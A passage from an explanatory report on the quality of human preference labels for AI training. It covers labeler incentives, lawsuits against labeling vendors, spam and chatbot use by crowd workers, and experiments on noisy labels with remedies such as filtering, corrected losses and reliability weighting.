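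A former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise marked down a response. The worker also said that managers did not always examine appeals properly, and that they advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks.

Most respondents also found the standards hard to understand. Only 14% said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. Some vagueness can be useful, as it seemed to be in the proofreading experiments, but people can't follow a standard they have never seen. Several workers said nobody told them why their work was rejected.

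The strongest sanction is removal from a project. Nearly a third of respondents (31%) had been suspended, without pay in 88% of cases. The threat of suspension encourages care only if careless workers are more likely to be suspended. Suppose a suspension lasts four weeks and costs the median worker $1,740. If careless work raises the chance of suspension in a given month from 5% to 15%, working carefully saves an expected $174 a month. If an automated system suspends careful and careless workers equally often, working carefully saves nothing. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months over an unexplained violation before a manager intervened. The worker concluded that automated flagging was the only reason, though the vendor may have had another that it did not disclose.

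Layoffs also weaken the threat of dismissal. Fraizer reports that hundreds of GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. Workers who expect a project to end soon regardless of their performance have little future income to protect by working carefully.

### What the lawsuits add

Workers have also sued over pay. In December 2024, former Outlier worker Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in San Francisco. He alleged that the company recruited people by promising $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to cut their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers in such cases, sued Scale AI the same month and its competitor Surge AI in May 2025, alleging among other things that both companies failed to pay for training. Another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale AI over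 wages on May 9, 2025, the day the federal Department of Labor dropped an investigation of the company, according to Gazetteer SF.

Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it misclassified employees as contractors, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline on Misclassified Workers*, a blog post by the law firm King & Siegel. The settlement does not establish that the claims were true.

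Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs* reports that by April 2026 Mercor had faced three class actions in seven months over its use of contractors. Contractors had also accused it of dismissing them and then offering them other work at a much lower hourly rate. More suits followed a data breach, and some plaintiffs alleged that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". In July, workers sued another company, which recruits college students to train AI models. They claimed that it called them contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods, according to Morse's *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (2026).

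None of these suits is about label quality, but a history of disputed payments makes labelers less likely to trust a promised bonus. The suits also show why vendors may hesitate to supervise contractors closely. Mercor's guide recommends classifying labelers as contractors, which it says means letting them decide when and how they work. Software that records labelers' screens could catch those who don't read what they label, but it could also help labelers argue in court that they are employees.

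### Spam in work for Google

In mid-2025, the business magazine *Inc.* reported on internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a program in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore summarizes the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into ...*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers were paid anyway, and that some who lost their accounts came back by disguising their location. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team and had too few people to track them down. Scale AI advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect chatbot text.

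Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne said that the story was full of inaccuracies. He said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers", in a statement that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) reproduces. Osborne denied that spam reached Google but not that people submitted it, so the company and its former contractors seem to agree that people did.

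The episode fits the incentive models well. If cheating is unlikely to be detected, and people who lose their accounts can open new ones, contributors risk almost nothing by submitting rubbish. But the figure of 800 comes from one person's memory, and it can't be turned into a rate without the total number of contributors. The union's survey doesn't provide a rate either, because it covered working conditions and not cheating, which few people would have admitted to anyway.

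The effect on Google's models is even less certain. Landymore suggests that the spam might explain some of the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence. Scale AI may have removed most of the spam, and Google may have discarded more. To trace a model's mistakes to the spam, someone would need to know which spam entries remained in the training data and train a comparable model without them.

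The kinds of spam in the documents were also relatively easy to notice, since a reviewer recognizes a paragraph of gibberish at once. But a random choice between two answers looks like any other choice, so a vendor could remove all the visible spam and still deliver many random labels.

### Labelers who ask a chatbot

Labelers who want to save time can also use a language model to do the work. The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 1, 2023, they paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk $1 for each summary of a medical abstract and received 46 different summaries. They estimated that people had used a language model for 33% to 46% of them.

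Their main method was a classifier, a small language model that they trained to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. The human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries from a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. For the machine examples, they gave ChatGPT the same instructions as the workers and collected 320 summaries. In tests, the classifier was right 99% of the time. It estimates the probability that each new summary is machine-written. With a threshold of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as synthetic, and with a threshold of 98%, 15 did (33%). Allowing for the small sample as well, the true share could have been from about 20% to 61%.

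To check the classifier, Veselovsky and colleagues recorded what people typed and pasted. Pasting alone is weak evidence that a summary is synthetic, because many workers copied passages from the abstract and rearranged them. But in 13 of the summaries with pasted text, the longest passage that matched the abstract word for word was less than a tenth as long as the abstract. The classifier marked 10 of these 13 as synthetic even at the strict threshold. It marked none of the five summaries that people typed without pasting. That last result is reassuring but not strong evidence that the classifier rarely mislabels honest work, since one that wrongly marked 40% of honest summaries would still mark none of the five about 8% of the time.

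The same group repeated the task on Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). Among 168 people on July 3, 2023, the classifier estimated language model use at 33% to 35%. Three weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions, 24.0% when the instructions directly asked people not to use language models, and 21.5% when the abstract appeared as an image, so that people could not copy its text. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers combined the request with the image, and to 15.8% when they combined the request with disabled copying and pasting.

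Asking people afterward whether they used a language model is less reliable than detecting it. The researchers identified 31 people who had almost certainly used one, because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. The preventive measures can also make detection harder, since blocking copying removes one of the best ways to catch people who cheat anyway.

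Ordinary quality checks might favor the cheaters. The summaries that the classifier marked as synthetic kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. They were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 46% against 27%, so an employer who compared workers with one another might have mistaken this agreement for competence.

These estimates are from mid-2023, and the researchers expected them to change as the tools improved. They also concern writing, where a chatbot saves much effort. A labeler choosing between two answers has less typing to avoid, but a chatbot may still save them several minutes of reading. The Scale AI documents and the firings of OpenAI contractors in 2026 show that people have used chatbots in work for AI companies, but not how often they let one choose a preference label.

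Labels that a labeler gets from a chatbot are difficult to detect, because a choice of A or B has no writing style. If labelers must also write a justification, a classifier can check it for signs of chatbot writing, but this only works if the labeler had the chatbot write the justification too. The usual consistency checks help little. A chatbot that gives the same verdict each time it sees an item passes the repeated-item test, and it should get most golden questions right because their answers are obvious.

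Measuring how often labelers agree can fail to reveal that they are using a chatbot. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of careful labelers prefer the same answer, so two of them agree 68% of the time. Suppose a popular chatbot picks the majority's answer on 70% of pairs and the other answer on the rest. If every labeler hands a random 30% of items to this chatbot, agreement stays at 68%. If they hand over 60%, it rises to 77%, which an auditor might take for an improvement. But on the pairs where the chatbot disagrees with the majority, the majority's answer would get only 32% of the labels, and the reward model would learn the opposite preference.

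Real chatbots are less uniform than that. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores often conflicted with its comparisons. Labelers who used different chatbots would also share fewer errors. A chatbot's judgment may also be sensible, and many developers collect AI feedback on purpose, which lets them choose the model and its instructions and test it for biases. A developer who receives the same judgments presented as human labels pays more for them and can't tell which preferences in the data came from people.

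Developers could look for labelers who agree unusually often with a particular chatbot. In the example above, a person who works unaided matches the chatbot on 62% of pairs, and one who consults it on 60% of pairs matches it on 85%. A hundred pairs are usually enough to tell these two apart. But the test would also flag an honest labeler whose choices happen to match the chatbot's, so a flag is better treated as a reason to review someone's work than as proof of cheating.

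## Training experiments with noisy labels

Researchers can measure how much bad labels matter by training on them. Some compare a system trained on human labels with one trained on error-free labels from a program. Others flip a chosen share of error-free labels, which lets them set the error rate exactly. These added errors are nearly always random, but real labelers also make systematic errors.

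### Human labels and simulated teachers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors made most of the comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each. Every task already had a scoring rule, which the researchers hid from the learner, so they could also train the same system on labels from a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip and see how much worse the human labels were.

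On eight robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient. On seven Atari games, a set of human labels often worked about as well as a set of the program's labels that was 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall could be due to labeling errors, inconsistency between contractors, or uneven working speeds, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. The experiment can't separate these causes. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

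Human labels sometimes give better training results than labels that perfectly follow a task's official score. Researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which a robot called Ant stood upright, which was a more useful hint than the official score. In the driving game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In both cases, people consistently departed from the official score in a way that happened to help.

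When training the reward model in these experiments, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the labeler had answered at random, because people make some errors however large the difference between two clips. This is the mixture model with a commitment level of η = 0.9, although the researchers did not estimate that figure.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced the contractors with programs that imitate imperfect judges.

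| Simulated teacher | How it labels a pair of clips |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Mistaken | Finds the better clip, then flips 10% of the labels |
| Skipping | Discards the pair if neither clip shows enough of the desired behavior |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 10% less weight than the one after it |

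They trained two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. On a difficult four-legged walking task, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the perfect one. Wrong choices thus did much more harm than declining to choose, which did little. This supports the proposal to let labelers abstain, at least when they have read both answers and can't decide.

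A labeler who clicked at random on 20% of clear pairs would match the mistaken teacher's flip rate of 10%, so fairly modest carelessness was enough to do damage. But robots in this kind of research often learn from few labels (700 in Christiano and colleagues' robotics comparison), which gives random errors little chance to cancel out. Later work such as *RIME* (2024) still tests with the mistaken teacher, which flips labels with a fixed probability.

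Only the short-sighted teacher makes a clearly systematic error, because it always favors the clip with the better ending. Lee and colleagues don't mention this teacher when they sum up which teachers caused poor performance.

### How much random error a language model tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on text. Because texts have no official score, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold reward model" on human preference labels and treated its scores as the truth.

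The researchers used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogues collected by Anthropic. In both, a language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They labeled the pairs with the gold model, corrupted some of the labels, and trained the language model on the resulting data with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They measured success by the win rate, which is how often the gold model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

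The researchers added noise to the labels in three ways. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise follows the temperature formula, so most errors fall on pairs that are close in quality. Gaussian noise adds a separate random error, drawn from a bell curve, to each answer's score before the scores are compared. It is meant to imitate labeling by an imperfect reward model, and its errors also fall mostly on close pairs. The researchers adjusted each kind of noise to produce flip rates from 5% to 50% and repeated the training five to ten times.

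Raising the flip rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At a flip rate of 45%, the trained model still beat its starting version more than half the time, but at 50%, training made the model worse. The three kinds of noise lowered the win rate about equally at any given flip rate.

The mixture model explains why the decline gets steeper. On clear pairs, a flip rate of ε corresponds to a commitment level of η = 1 − 2ε, and the number of labels needed to settle a close comparison is proportional to 1/η².

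| Flip rate | Share of coin-flip labels that would cause it | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 40% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 60% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 80% | 25 times |
| 45% | 90% | 100 times |

A large dataset has more labels than training needs, so the first errors do little harm. The dialogue task drew on about 160,000 dialogues, which would give 640,000 pairs if the researchers used them all. At a flip rate of 45%, those labels would contain about as much information as 6,400 clean ones, which is apparently still enough to help. At 50% they contain no information, but training still changes the model, and arbitrary changes to a model that already writes sensible answers are more likely to make it worse than better. A developer with fewer labels would presumably see performance fall sharply at a lower flip rate.

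These results are fairly reassuring about random clicking on its own, since labelers would have to guess on four pairs in five to reach a flip rate of 40%. But labels also contain other errors. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' labels disagree with a reference judgment. If hard pairs and differences of opinion already flip 30% of labels, random clicking on half of all pairs would raise the flip rate to 40%.

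The settings that Gao and colleagues report for stochastic noise imply that a labeler who followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, using the gold model's scores, would have a flip rate of about 21% on the summaries and 29% on the dialogues. The standard theory assumes that labelers are no more careful than this, so a flip rate of 20% or 30% isn't evidence of carelessness.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This generally failed and sometimes lowered the win rate, probably because the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the results considerably worse.

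The researchers expect their findings to apply to other training methods and language models but did not test this. The win rate also can't detect the gold model's own biases, because that model both supplied the correct labels and judged the results. If it had picked up a bias from its human labelers, such as overrating long answers, a policy with the same bias would have scored well.

### Errors that follow a pattern

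In all three kinds of noise, the errors are independent of each other. But tired or hurried people are more likely to rely on the same cue, and the resulting correlated errors change what the reward model learns even when the flip rate stays the same.

Suppose labelers judge 30% of pairs without reading them, and the longer answer is better half the time. Whether they flip a coin on those pairs or always choose the longer answer, they flip 15% of the labels on clear pairs. But when two answers are equally good and differ in length, coin flips leave the labels split 50 to 50, while always choosing the longer answer splits them 65 to 35 in its favor. That split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.62 for length alone, so the policy can raise its reward on almost every prompt by writing more.

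Gao and colleagues conclude that the flip rate matters but the type of noise doesn't. That holds for the three types they tested, none of which contains a pattern that a reward model could learn. Real reward models tend to overrate the same qualities in one answer after another, and even the study's Gaussian noise doesn't reproduce this. The researchers left out B-Pref's short-sighted teacher because readers don't usually judge a text by its last part, but a hurried reader may well judge it by the first few lines.

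Collecting new labels during training corrects some mistakes in a reward model, but not a bias toward longer answers that it learned from labelers. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the learner sometimes exploited gaps in what the reward model had learned. In the game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Labels collected during training can prevent this, because labelers see the strange behavior and reject it. But labelers who pick the longer answer will also approve of the even longer answers that the policy has learned to write.

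A developer could easily extend Gao and colleagues' experiment to test this by training one model on labels with 15% random flips and another on labels in which a length shortcut flips the same share, then having careful people compare the two models. Experiments that filter human labels are more realistic than those with injected noise, because human labels contain both kinds of error.

### Filtering

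Gao and colleagues' most successful remedy was to train only on pairs for which the gold model favored one answer with high confidence. An 80% confidence threshold, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, removed more than half of the pairs but improved the win rate at every flip rate, on both tasks, when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian. A 99% threshold left too little data and made the results worse.

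The same filter did not help against random noise. It removes pairs that are close in quality, regardless of their labels. Stochastic and Gaussian errors occur mostly on those pairs, but random flips are just as common on pairs with a clear difference in quality. The filter therefore does not help with errors from people who click without reading. It also requires the gold model, which no developer has.

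A filter for careless clicks has to compare each label with the reward gap. In the mixture model with η = 0.7, 97% of the labels for the worse answer are careless clicks when the gap is 5, but only 44% are when the gap is 1. A developer can discard labels that contradict a very wide gap and lose few honest judgments. Measuring the gap requires a reward model that has not already learned the labelers' mistakes.

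Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered real human labels without a gold model. They trained a first reward model on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, then ranked the answer pairs by the gap between its two scores. They trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the widest gaps, and used each to train a language model. For comparison, they did the same with random subsets of equal size. The language models were larger and newer than Gao and colleagues' but still date from 2023. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the language models' answers beat those human labelers had preferred.

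| Language model | Before training on preferences | All labels | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44% | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 64% | 69% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 53% | 67% | 62% | 74% |

The filtered and random subsets both have an advantage over the full dataset, because their scores are the best of several subset sizes, while the full dataset has a single result. Filtering still beat the random subsets by 6 to 11 points. In the first three rows, which use 512 test answers per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 to 3 points, so the gain from filtering seems real.

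However, it probably does not come from removing careless labels. Lin and colleagues used the absolute size of the gap, so their filter also drops pairs with a small gap and keeps pairs with a wide gap even when the label is wrong. They had GPT-4 judge a sample of pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of the sample with the widest gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the original human label 83% of the time. The filter would keep the other 17%, some of which may be careless clicks.

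The filtered reward models also predicted human choices no more accurately than those trained on random subsets, but they gave wider gaps between answers' scores. As with shrunken rewards, the effect on training depends on the size of the gap relative to the drift penalty, so part of the gain may come from the policy having more freedom to change. A developer could check this by lowering the penalty when training with the unfiltered reward model and seeing whether the resulting policy does as well.

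This kind of filter could be harmful if labelers share a shortcut, such as favoring long answers. The first reward model would then give long answers high scores, and the pairs with the widest score gaps would often be ones that differ greatly in length. Keeping only those pairs would strengthen the bias.

Filters based on experts' answers don't have this problem. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about a hundred crowd workers with no experience in robotics research or reinforcement learning to compare clips of robots, games and simulated driving. The researchers mixed in items that experts had already labeled, then discarded work that was too inaccurate on these items. They also checked labels as they came in and rewrote the task description when they saw common problems.

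The researchers tested these measures on a left-turn driving task, in which five workers each labeled 100 clips under three conditions. Agreement with experts was lowest when workers saw only the task description. It rose when workers also saw five examples with explanations, and reached 98% when the researchers added the filter. The test was small, the task had fairly objective standards, and the results combine the effects of better instructions and stricter selection.

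Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on crowd labels, on labels from a program, and on hand-written rewards. Across three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with program labels and 70% with hand-written rewards. On nine robot-movement tasks, how crowd labels compared with program labels depended heavily on the training method.

| Learning algorithm and reward model | Crowd labels | Program labels |
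|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 73 | 74 |
| TD3BC, simple network | 52 | 75 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 72 | 63 |

On this scale, 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert performance. With only three runs per task, chance may explain some of these differences. Still, a loss of 23 points in one row and none in another suggests that the harm from imperfect labels depends on the learner as well as the labels. The comparisons don't show how much the filter helped the policies, because they don't include policies trained on the unfiltered labels.

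An accuracy filter can catch a systematic error if the golden questions expose it. Suppose a labeler always picks the longer answer. If the longer answer is better on 80% of the golden questions, the labeler scores 80% and might pass. If it is better on only half of them, the labeler scores 50% and fails. But the developer has to anticipate the shortcut and use questions with clear answers. Where labelers legitimately disagree, removing some of them can change the verdict, as it did for some of the harm ratings in the audit by Ghafouri and colleagues.

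### Smoothed and corrected losses

Some developers keep every label and change the training formula instead. Ordinary training assigns each label a loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Label smoothing treats a label for A as only probably right. With an assumed flip rate of ε, it uses

(1 − ε) × L(A) + ε × L(B)

where L(A) is the ordinary loss for a label favoring A and L(B) the loss for one favoring B. This discourages the model from becoming too certain about any single label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, cite work by Wang and others in which it improved reward models trained on noisy data. But they point out that it biases the result, and they propose a corrected loss that equals the loss on clean labels on average.

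The correction follows from simple algebra. Give the recorded label a weight a and the opposite label a weight b. A flip occurs with probability ε, so if the true label is A, the average loss is

L(A) × [(1 − ε)a + εb] + L(B) × [εa + (1 − ε)b]

To match the clean loss, L(A), the first bracket must equal 1 and the second must equal 0. Solving the two equations gives

a = (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and b = −ε / (1 − 2ε)

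At a flip rate of 15%, the correction gives the recorded label a weight of 1.21 and the opposite label a weight of −0.21. Smoothing would give them weights of 0.85 and 0.15. The correction therefore adjusts the loss in the opposite direction from smoothing, which moves each label toward a tie.

The table's first column of results uses the earlier example in which careful labelers prefer A 80% of the time and all labelers click at random on 30% of items. The second uses the example in which labelers always pick the longer answer on those items, although careful labelers prefer the shorter one. Both assume a flip rate of 15% and plenty of labels for each pair.

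| Training formula | Random clicks: learned gap (true gap 1.39) | Length shortcut: learned gap (true gap −0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | +0.32 |
| Label smoothing | 0.61 | +0.22 |
| Corrected loss | 1.39 | +0.47 |

The corrected loss exactly undoes the effect of random clicks, while smoothing shrinks the gap further. But when labelers share a shortcut, the correction makes a bad result worse. It corrects for excess errors in the minority labels, but in this example the excess errors are in the majority labels. Smoothing weakens the wrong preference but doesn't reverse it.

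The mixture formula from earlier in the report also recovers the gap of 1.39, because a flip rate of 15% and a commitment level of 0.7 give the same choice probabilities on every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average value of the mixture formula's loss differs from the clean loss. With enough data, however, minimizing it still leads to the right answer if the flip rate is correct, and implausible labels have very little influence. The corrected loss gives those labels more influence than ordinary training does. If the model has learned a gap of 5 in favor of A, a label for B pushes against that gap with a force of 1.21, and the method relies on many such pushes canceling out.

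The corrected loss is risky when each pair has only one label. At ε = 0.15, a label for A keeps widening the gap, with a gradient of at least 0.21 in magnitude however wide the gap is. A flexible model could therefore keep increasing its confidence in a mistaken label. Smoothing stops widening the gap at 1.73, which may be why it can help in practice despite its bias.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of their method is at most of order

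1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of adjustable parameters, for a simplified kind of language model. To keep this bound constant, n has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same rate as in the earlier table. Correcting for noise therefore removes the bias but can't restore the lost information.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that their loss did better than ordinary DPO and smoothing on film-review text and on Anthropic's dialogue data. They had flipped labels at random, so the noise matched the method's assumptions. With real labels, the developer has to estimate ε. They recommend cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on labels left out of training. But those labels contain the same human errors, so a shortcut shared by many annotators would look like a genuine preference. Golden questions are a better way to estimate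 ε, as they are for η.

A wrong estimate of the flip rate makes the correction inaccurate. If the true rate in the random-click example were 5% and the developer assumed 15%, the corrected loss would produce a gap of 2.05 instead of 1.39. The same problem arises within a single dataset if labelers read short answers carefully and click at random on long ones, because one value of ε is then too high for the pairs of short answers and too low for the pairs of long ones.

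### Weighting labelers by reliability

If the developer knows who made each label, it can rely more on some people than on others. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a review by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), describes several ways to do this. A majority vote, the simplest way to combine labels, treats all labelers as equally reliable and their errors as independent. A weighted vote still treats errors as independent but allows reliability to differ. If a labeler is right with probability w on every item, and A and B are equally likely to be better, the best weight is ln(w/(1 − w)). Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote seven people who are right 60% of the time and get 0.41 each.

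The developer can estimate w without known answers. Dawid and Skene showed in the 1970s how to infer each labeler's error rates from the labels alone, assuming that labelers err independently given the true answer. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 90.5% of pairs, while Carl agrees with each of them on only 63.5%. If all three err independently, and each has the same error rate whichever answer is correct, these figures imply that Ann and Ben are right 95% of the time and Carl 65%. A labeler who guessed at random would agree with everyone half the time and get a weight of zero.

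Now suppose Ann and Ben always pick the longer answer, which is better on 60% of pairs, and Carl reads carefully and is right 95% of the time. Ann and Ben agree on every pair, and Carl agrees with each of them on 59%. The same calculation would estimate Ann and Ben's accuracy at 100% and Carl's at 59%, so it would give almost all the weight to the two people who aren't reading. Ibrahim and colleagues warn about a deliberate version of this problem, in which labelers collude to mislead the system. Labelers who consult the same chatbot could have a similar effect without colluding.

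Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so agreement between labelers cannot be measured directly. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that estimate each labeler's reliability and the items' scores together. They give more weight to labelers whose choices fit the learned scores. These methods work well against scattered errors, but if most labelers use the same shortcut, the learned scores will reflect it and the labelers who don't use it will look unreliable.

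Newer methods allow error rates to depend on the item as well as the labeler. One of them, COINNet, assumes that each labeler has a stable pattern of errors, with occasional exceptions on unusual items. On an image-classification dataset with human labels, it reached 94% accuracy, while four methods that assume the same error rates for every item scored between 61% and 81%. Its lead was much smaller on two other datasets. Its assumption suits a labeler who sometimes misreads an odd picture better than one who skims every long answer, because the skimmer's errors on long answers are routine. A developer who suspects skimming could include golden questions of different lengths and estimate reliability separately for short and long answers.
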